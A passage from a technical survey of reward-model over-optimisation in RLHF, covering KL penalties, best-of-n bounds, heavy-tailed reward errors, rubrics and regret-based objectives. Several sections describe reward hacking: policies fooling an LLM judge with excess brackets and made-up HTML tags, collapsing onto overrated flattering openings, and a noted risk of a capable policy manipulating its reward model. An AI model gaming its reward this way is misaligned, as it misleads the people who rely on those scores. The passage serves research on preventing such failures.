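The derivation assumes that no answer comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper limit. If the reference policy has two equally likely answers, the KL divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, which it reaches if best-of-n always picks the same answer. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. At n = 100, even the most likely answer must have a probability far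 below 1 in 10,000. Long chat replies easily meet this condition, but one-word answers don't. For short answers, Beirami and colleagues estimate the KL divergence from the probability that the reference policy gives to each answer that best-of-n selects.

The highest-scoring of n answers beats a fresh sample from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same score, which is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100. Increasing n further can hardly improve this win rate, but it gives the reward model more chances to overrate an answer.

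Reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change its wording in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. A KL target of 6 nats taken from a best-of-n experiment would therefore stop a PPO run much too early. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the early gains of best-of-n, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

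### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy reward is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions with an average of zero. An answer with proxy reward P then has an expected gold reward of

P · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, each additional point of proxy reward raises the gold reward by 0.8 points on average. Optimisation therefore raises the gold reward by less than the proxy reward, but never lowers it.

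The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy's outputs become less like those the reward model was trained on, or if the noise produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does, as the next section discusses. Gao and colleagues think growing errors, such as rewarding extra length beyond the point where it helps, caused most of the decline in their experiments, and they attribute the β terms mainly to such errors. Ordinary noise affects α, making the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward from the start.

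### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models delayed the fall in true quality. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all the proxy reward model sizes, while β decreased smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a lower β makes it later and higher.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Reusing the same data did not help. Averaged over the sizes tested, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, with no change in the gold reward after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

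Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with the usual 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that a much more capable policy might deliberately manipulate its reward model, in which case these formulas might no longer hold.

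Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and use them to retrain the reward model. If they do this k times, at equal steps of d, and α and β stay the same each time, the formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. In the example with a peak at 20 nats, four rounds would raise the gain at that point from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the distances d from successive rounds add up. The prediction must fail for very large k, since each round would then involve hardly any training.

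### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers train a reward model on M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theory treats each possible answer's gold reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant, so p measures how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. The gain then can't exceed

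σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

There is a separate argument for each part of the minimum. The KL limit follows from the exact solution in the previous section, where E[r] − β · KL was never more than β · log Z. Applied to the gold reward, with its average subtracted, this gives

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β),

for every positive value of the KL coefficient β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ · √(2K).

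The data limit comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the data gives only an average reward. The policy can at best pick the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ · √(2 · log N). The 1 inside the data limit's logarithm covers the case where no relevant answer is above average.

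Ten times as much data raises the data limit by log 10, so it supports about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. The reward improves much more slowly. For example, if pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the upper limit on the gain rises only from 3.9σ to 4.5σ.

The figure of 2.3 nats comes from the upper limit, which may be too high. To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among √(2M) answers. This replaces log(pM) with roughly log(p√M), so ten times the data adds only 1.15 nats. The true figure for a given dataset could be anywhere between 1.15 and 2.3 nats. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the theory can be used to adjust a KL target that already works, but not to choose the first one.

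The theory also doesn't predict a fall in gold reward. It uses an ideal proxy, the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so optimising the proxy further can't reduce the gold reward on average. This isn't guaranteed for a trained reward model.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, sampled 600 answers to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They then fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M) to these values. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

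| Proxy parameters | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

For the 4-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, √log M reached 0.972. In the noisy runs, the gold reward gap set the probability of each label, and about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers by the exponential-tilt formula instead of choosing the best one.

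The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. The two fit equally well with the smallest proxy, and only the larger proxies with noiseless labels showed a statistically significant difference. They are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't directly test how the KL divergence at the peak changes with M. And since more comparisons always meant more prompts, some of the improvement may have come from covering more topics.

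### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

A developer can keep a policy near the peak of gold reward by penalising its KL divergence from the initial policy or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues compared these methods by training with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward. The higher proxy reward fits the theory, because the exponential-tilt solution has the highest proxy reward possible at a given divergence. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping early.

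Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. PPO limits how far each batch can move the policy, so it slows the drift from the initial policy even without a penalty (β = 0). The researchers did not know why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

In later experiments, the KL penalty looks more useful. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its output random. They used RLOO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable at all three sizes. At the same learning rate, runs with the entropy bonus soon over-optimised. A learning rate ten times lower stabilised the smallest and largest models, but at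 that rate the smallest did just as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at a rate twenty times lower, and never beat the model it started from.

The KL penalty on an answer, β · log(π/π_ref), grows as the policy makes the answer more probable than the reference does, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus is proportional to −log π, so it is larger for answers that are less probable under the policy, however strange they are, and nothing pulls the policy towards sensible text. Restricting PPO's step size to nearly zero did not fix this.

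These runs show that an entropy bonus can't replace the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün did not compare the penalty with early stopping at each method's best checkpoint, so we can't tell from these runs whether the penalty works better. They also ran each configuration only once, on a single task.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a more direct test using Qwen2.5 models trained on general instructions. Every run was stopped early based on its win rate during training, and the strength of each method was tuned. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results against reference answers.

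| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Early stopping and gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points, whereas the second and third rows would match if a penalty were equivalent to early stopping. One likely reason for the disagreement with Gao and colleagues is that the algorithm in these runs made a single update per batch without PPO's limits on step size, which left the unpenalised policy unconstrained. Tuning may also account for some of the gap, since the penalised method had an extra setting to search over.

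Gradient regularisation did better than the penalty, even though it does not measure drift. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training towards policies whose proxy reward hardly changes when their weights change slightly. The method relies on the idea that exploits tend to be narrow spikes in the proxy reward, so it could still settle on a broad one. Its theory also assumes that the policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, whereas a language model chooses from discrete tokens.

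The same paper's results with reference resets, mentioned in the previous section, are evidence against the claim that the gold reward depends only on the KL divergence. They suggest that policies that drift equally far can differ a lot in quality. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets gave a win rate of 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for the best fixed penalty.

Even with a penalty, training still needs to stop in time. In the sweep by Ono and colleagues, the Pythia policy lost most of its gains by the end of the run, even with the best β. Saving checkpoints and evaluating them independently would have recovered most of that loss.

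### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for long mathematical reasoning, drops it because the policy has to move far from its starting point to learn such reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several other recipes that omit the penalty. It also lists two that keep it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, and these report large improvements too.

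The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 pulled a 7-billion-parameter model back towards the reference model during the second stage of training. The KL divergence dropped almost to zero, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving. The same coefficient can be negligible in another training recipe. Anthropic used it in 2022 and thought it probably made little difference, since the penalty for a drift of under 100 nats was less than 0.1 points of reward.

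*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open family of language models, states that removing the penalty does not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. That conclusion should not be carried over to learned rewards, because these recipes mostly use rewards that a program can check. A correct answer to an equation remains correct however far the policy has drifted, whereas a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. *DAPO* uses a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, specifically to avoid the exploitation of a reward model.

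The gradient regularisation experiments separate the effect of the reward from that of the task by training Qwen2.5 models on the same school mathematics problems, GSM8K, with two kinds of reward. Either a rule checked the answers, or a small language model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the true accuracy after training.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
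|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty did not help the larger model when a rule set the reward, and it lowered the smaller model's performance by 8 percentage points. When a judge set the reward, training without the penalty destroyed the larger model's ability to do the task. Without the penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, and in the smaller model's runs, true accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising. Early stopping would have helped only if someone had been checking the answers by another method.

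Rule-based rewards can also be over-optimised. In the same experiments, a policy trained without a penalty received separate rewards for format and correctness, and it focused too much on format, which was easier.

Even where a penalty helps, it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because training still maximises a wrong reward, though over a smaller set of policies. *ARMOR* shows that at moderate values of β, a policy can still collapse onto a shortcut with little penalty if the reference policy already uses it. For example, if 5% of the reference policy's answers contain a flattering opening that the reward model overrates, making every answer do so gives a KL divergence of only log 20, or about 3 nats. A β large enough to prevent this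 would also hold back useful changes, since the penalty applies to both.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the exponential-tilt solution, rearranged to express the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

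loss = −log sigmoid( β · log( π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) ).

Here β is again the KL coefficient. The policy is in effect its own reward model, so there is no separate proxy reward to monitor. Quality can still rise and then fall.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's log-sigmoid loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty, β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The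 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, over-optimised less and showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d = √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak but do not show which formula describes it.

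Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the policy's implied reward ordered correctly, did not help find the peak. It had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

Part of the cause is that the loss depends only on answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where one labeller preferred the first to the second and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy raises or lowers the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. A policy that splits its answers evenly between them does this, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. In reinforcement learning, the policy would produce that third answer during training and a reward model would at least score it.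 DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the loss can stay the same while probability moves to an answer outside the set.

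## When a KL penalty fails: rare answers with very high scores

The proxy reward of an answer is the sum of two parts,

proxy reward = V + X,

where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in search of high proxy rewards, but whether this protects V depends on the distribution of the errors. If very large errors are common enough, a policy can raise its proxy reward without limit while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero and its true value stays the same.

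### Independent error slows the gain but doesn't reverse it

As the previous section explained, if the value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, value makes up a fraction Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) of the rise in proxy reward, so the error slows the improvement in value but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues proved that nearly the same split holds if the value is normal and the error is small and bounded, whatever the shape of its distribution.

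Many other error distributions are just as harmless. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of an answer with value V and error X by e^((V + X)/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If the error is independent of the value, and e^(X/β) has a finite average under the reference policy, the policy weights value by e^(V/β) alone, and average value can only rise as β falls. Optimisation can fail if the error depends on the answer's value, or if extreme errors are so common that the average of e^(X/β) is infinite.

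Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso give an example of dependence in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. True value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model makes no error on answers whose value is below −1 or above 1, but on the mediocre answers in between its error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of value, so the reward model has no overall bias. If a developer accepts only answers that score above 1, their average value is 0.74. With a threshold of 3, it falls to 0.34, because very few answers are truly worth 3 and most of those that pass are mediocre ones with a large error. (The paper gives 0 as the limit for very high thresholds. The correct limit is 1, because the highest totals come from the top of the mediocre range.)

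### Light and heavy tails

The second kind of failure depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows.

The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

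Rarity in nats, −log P(X > x), shows why this matters for a KL penalty.

| Distribution of the error | Rarity of an error above 10 | Rarity of an error above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 53 nats | 5,006 nats |
| Exponential, P(X > x) = e^(−x) | 10 nats | 100 nats |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats |

If a small share p of a policy's replies are answers with a rarity of L nats, this adds about p · (L + log p) nats of KL divergence and raises the proxy reward by about p times the size of the error. With the exponential distribution, each point of error takes about one nat, however large the error is. With the power law, the nats per point fall from 0.69 at an error of 10 to 0.14 at an error of 100, and they keep falling as the error grows, so for any β, a large enough error raises the proxy reward by more than the KL penalty.

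Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, a small enough KL divergence also keeps its average close to where it started. They call this combination of high proxy reward and little change in true value catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the best policy's average value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

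The proof of the first result constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of all answers scoring above t to some small p, and scaling down the probabilities of the other answers to make room. A language model can in principle represent this policy, because any distribution over complete answers can be expressed as a sequence of next-token probabilities.

Suppose the errors follow the power law 1/x³ and are independent of value. Errors above t then average 1.5t.

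| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Policy's probability | Rise in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

Each row has ten times the proxy reward of the row above and a smaller KL divergence. True value doesn't change, because the policy selects answers by their error alone. In the last row, 9,999 replies out of 10,000 are typical of the reference policy, and a chart of average KL divergence would show almost no training effect.

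The same failure occurs without a KL penalty if a developer accepts all answers that score above a threshold. Suppose answers are worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the errors follow the same power law. Among answers that score above 3, the average value is 0.78. Above 10 it is 0.29, and above 100 it is 0.03, hardly better than picking at random. With exponential errors, the average would stay at 0.76 for any threshold of 3 or more. When errors are heavy-tailed and values are modest, a very high score is almost always due to a large error.

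These results show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in an ordinary penalised run both the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow, which leaves room for value to improve. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. They expect, but don't prove, that once rare exploits supply most of the reward, making them more extreme will raise the reward more than improving ordinary answers, and the policy can stay within the KL target by giving up quality elsewhere. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and the next section covers ways to bound the reward.

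### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, have heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 short answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. One outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to interpret, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

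Sampling rarely finds extreme answers, so they also ran a search that changes tokens to maximise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, only a few points above an average answer, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it for 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. That is over 500 nats per point, far more than the exploits in the power-law example require.

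This is decent evidence that these two models had light tails, but other models may not. A sample of 16,000 answers shows the distribution only down to a rarity of about 9.7 nats, and PPO runs often drift much further than that. The token search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The error could also be heavy-tailed even if the total score is light-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

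If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error can't explain the over-optimisation that researchers keep measuring. Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that errors depend on value, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make answers worse. Excess length is a likely example. They also say that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

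### A rare bad answer with a slightly higher score

Dependence can cause serious harm even when every score lies in a narrow range. The economist Joshua Gans gives an example with three possible answers in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Each answer has a true probability of being acceptable to the user. The reward is 0.6 times this probability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature unrelated to quality.

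| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst but has the highest reward, by 0.02 points. A developer would probably miss this, because the third answer is so rare that the reward model correctly orders 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy. Gans works out the starting point and the limit as the penalty vanishes, and the exponential-tilt formula gives the values in between.

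| β | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference policy) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.3 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.9 |

Acceptability rises and then falls, as in the fitted over-optimisation curves. At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the only way to gain more reward is to replace the first answer with the third. As β falls from 0.03 to 0.005, the average reward rises by just 0.014 while acceptability drops by 0.31.

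The third answer's reference probability of only 2% delays the damage. It doesn't become more likely than the first until e^(0.02/β) exceeds 24.5, the ratio of their reference probabilities, which happens at about β = 0.006. Best-of-n protects the user less well here because it picks the third answer whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens 87% of the time with n = 100.

### Errors among the best answers matter most

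Pair accuracy doesn't reveal the problem in this example because it weights each mistake by how often the reference policy produces the answers, while training weights mistakes very differently. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model's mistakes about the best answers cause most over-optimisation.

They measure an answer's true quality by its percentile among the reference policy's answers, and assume that the reward model gives some answers the wrong percentile. The KL divergence of the best policy then depends only on β, however badly the reward model misranks the answers. An answer that the reward model puts at percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets a weight proportional to e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, the answers that the reward model ranks in the top tenth make up 63% of the policy's output, and those it ranks in the bottom tenth make up less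 than 0.01%.

Consider two faulty reward models. One reverses the order of all answers in the bottom half, and the other does the same in the top half. Each orders exactly 75% of random pairs correctly. Their formula gives these win rates against the reference policy:

| KL, in nats | Perfect reward model | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
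| 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

With the bottom half reversed, the policy soon does as well as with a perfect reward model, but with the top half reversed, it improves a little and then loses nearly everything it gained. This simplified model assumes that equally good answers always get the same score, so it leaves out the spurious feature in Gans's example. But the exponential weighting applies to any policy trained under a KL penalty.

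It is hard to make a reward model more accurate on excellent answers because the reference policy rarely writes them. Developers can get them from a stronger language model, but the reward model may then learn that model's style instead of what makes its answers good. *Chasing the Tail* added 5,000 such answers to the training data of a Bradley-Terry reward model, but this didn't help the reward model guide the policy.

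The paper uses rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two high-scoring answers and added or refined criteria based on their differences. For a medical prompt about serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

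The experiments varied the answers used for this refinement. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the "diverse" set drew on 16 answers per prompt from several strong models. Each set of rubrics then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a much stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 when comparing two strong answers from Qwen3-8B and when comparing two weak answers from the base model.

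| Rubrics | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, strong answers | Agreement, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

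(Agreement can fall below 50% because the paper counts ties as wrong.)

Refining the rubrics on one good pair improved them more on weak answers, while refining them on one great pair improved them more on strong answers and produced the better policy in both subjects. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. With four diverse pairs, the decline came much later.

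GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies. The researchers chose this to rule out disagreement between the source of the reward and the judge, but it means the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because it uses criteria from medical experts. The score there rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones. The diverse rubrics also did slightly worse than the four great pairs on strong answers, yet produced better policies. With 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

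### Changing the objective instead of limiting the policy

Rubrics try to correct the proxy reward. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead accept that the proxy is wrong in unknown ways and propose training a policy that should do reasonably well anyway. They regard a KL penalty as only a last resort.

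Wang and colleagues treat the true scores as unknown and, for each prompt, consider every set of scores that differs from the proxy's by at most δ points in total. They minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's score and the best score that any policy could have achieved under the same true scores. Standard robust optimisation would instead pick the policy with the best worst-case score.

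Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0, and δ = 1. If the policy always gives the first answer, the worst case is that the second is really worth 3.5, which gives a regret of 0.5. If it gives the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%, the largest possible regret is 0.375, the lowest any policy can achieve. Maximising the worst-case score would split the replies evenly between the two, even though the proxy scores the first higher. Wang and colleagues consider this too pessimistic because it discards the proxy's ranking.

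A real policy has too many possible answers for an exact solution, so the practical algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of each sampled answer before GRPO computes the advantages. The calculation behind the bonus favours answers with a high proxy reward that the policy gives too rarely. The error budget δ grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts.

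Wang and colleagues tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy agreed with a larger, separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL at the peak, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 33 |
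| Best worst-case score | 0.79 | 33 |
| Least worst-case regret, bonus to one answer per group | 1.17 | 29 |
| Least worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 32 |

The full method beat GRPO by 0.16 points, but its simpler version did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so much of the benefit depends on how the bonus is implemented. The gold reward model also helped to set δ and tune the other settings, and a developer without one would need human judgements for this. None of these runs had a KL penalty in the training loss, so the experiment can't show whether the method beats a well-chosen penalty. Someone still had to stop each run near its peak.

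The paper proves that minimising regret gives at least as much true value as maximising the worst-case score whenever the proxy ranks every answer correctly. This comparison is of limited help, because always giving the top-ranked answer would then be better than either method.

### The case for a limit

Gans's example shows that a KL limit can help in a way that robustness to reward errors doesn't. The exact regret-minimising policy depends only on the scores and δ, not on how often the reference policy gives each answer. For the three answers, its average acceptability is at most 0.633 for any δ, compared with 0.743 for the untrained reference policy and 0.861 for the penalised policy at β = 0.03. The practical algorithm would probably do better than the exact solution, because it starts from the reference policy and would seldom sample the third answer early in training, which informally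 limits drift.

The mathematics in Wang and colleagues also supports some kind of limit. For any λ > 0, they show that

average size of error ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL + log E_ref[e^(λ · size of error)] ).

The second term in the brackets depends only on the reference policy. If the errors are light-tailed, this term is finite for a small enough λ, so limiting the KL divergence also limits the reward model's average error on the policy's answers. If they are heavy-tailed, the term is infinite for every λ, and the inequality sets no limit on that error. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) similarly proves performance guarantees for KL-regularised learning with an imperfect reward model only when the noise is light-tailed, and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

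For heavy tails, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend a stricter limit based on Rényi divergence. This is a family of measures with an order α above 1, and it approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is

D₂ = log E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a very rare answer adds little to the total. D₂ averages the ratio before taking the logarithm, so the same answer can make it large. In the power-law table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0045 nats from the first row to the last, while D₂ rises from 9.2 to 36.8. If the proxy reward has a standard deviation of s under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in mean proxy reward to s · √(e^D₂ − 1), so capping D₂ at 1 limits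 the gain to about 1.3s.

Their experiments used rewards with artificially heavy tails and rewards open to attack through particular tokens. In both, penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergence kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. A limit on Rényi divergence is harder to enforce in practice because it depends on answers that the policy rarely gives. In the last row of the power-law table, the exploit appears once in 10,000 answers, so 95% of batches of 500 would not contain it and would show no drift.

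An ordinary KL penalty remains a sensible precaution for the light-tailed errors that researchers have measured. Gans recommends a larger β when developers doubt their reward model and have to build its preferences into the policy. If they can sample several answers and choose among them later, he prefers to leave the policy more general. Choosing among the answers still requires a scorer that can detect the rare bad one.

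## Normalising, bounding and adding rewards before the policy update

Developers can transform each score before the policy update without retraining the reward model. The mildest formula subtracts a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The strongest maps every score into the range from 0 to 1, which bounds the reward and so rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

### From subtraction to the sigmoid

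Subtracting a baseline changes the reward from r to r − b(x), where b can depend on the prompt but not on the answer. The difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt stays the same, so an answer that the reward model overrates by 10 points is still overrated by 10 points.

Whitening also divides by a standard deviation:

(r − μ) / s,

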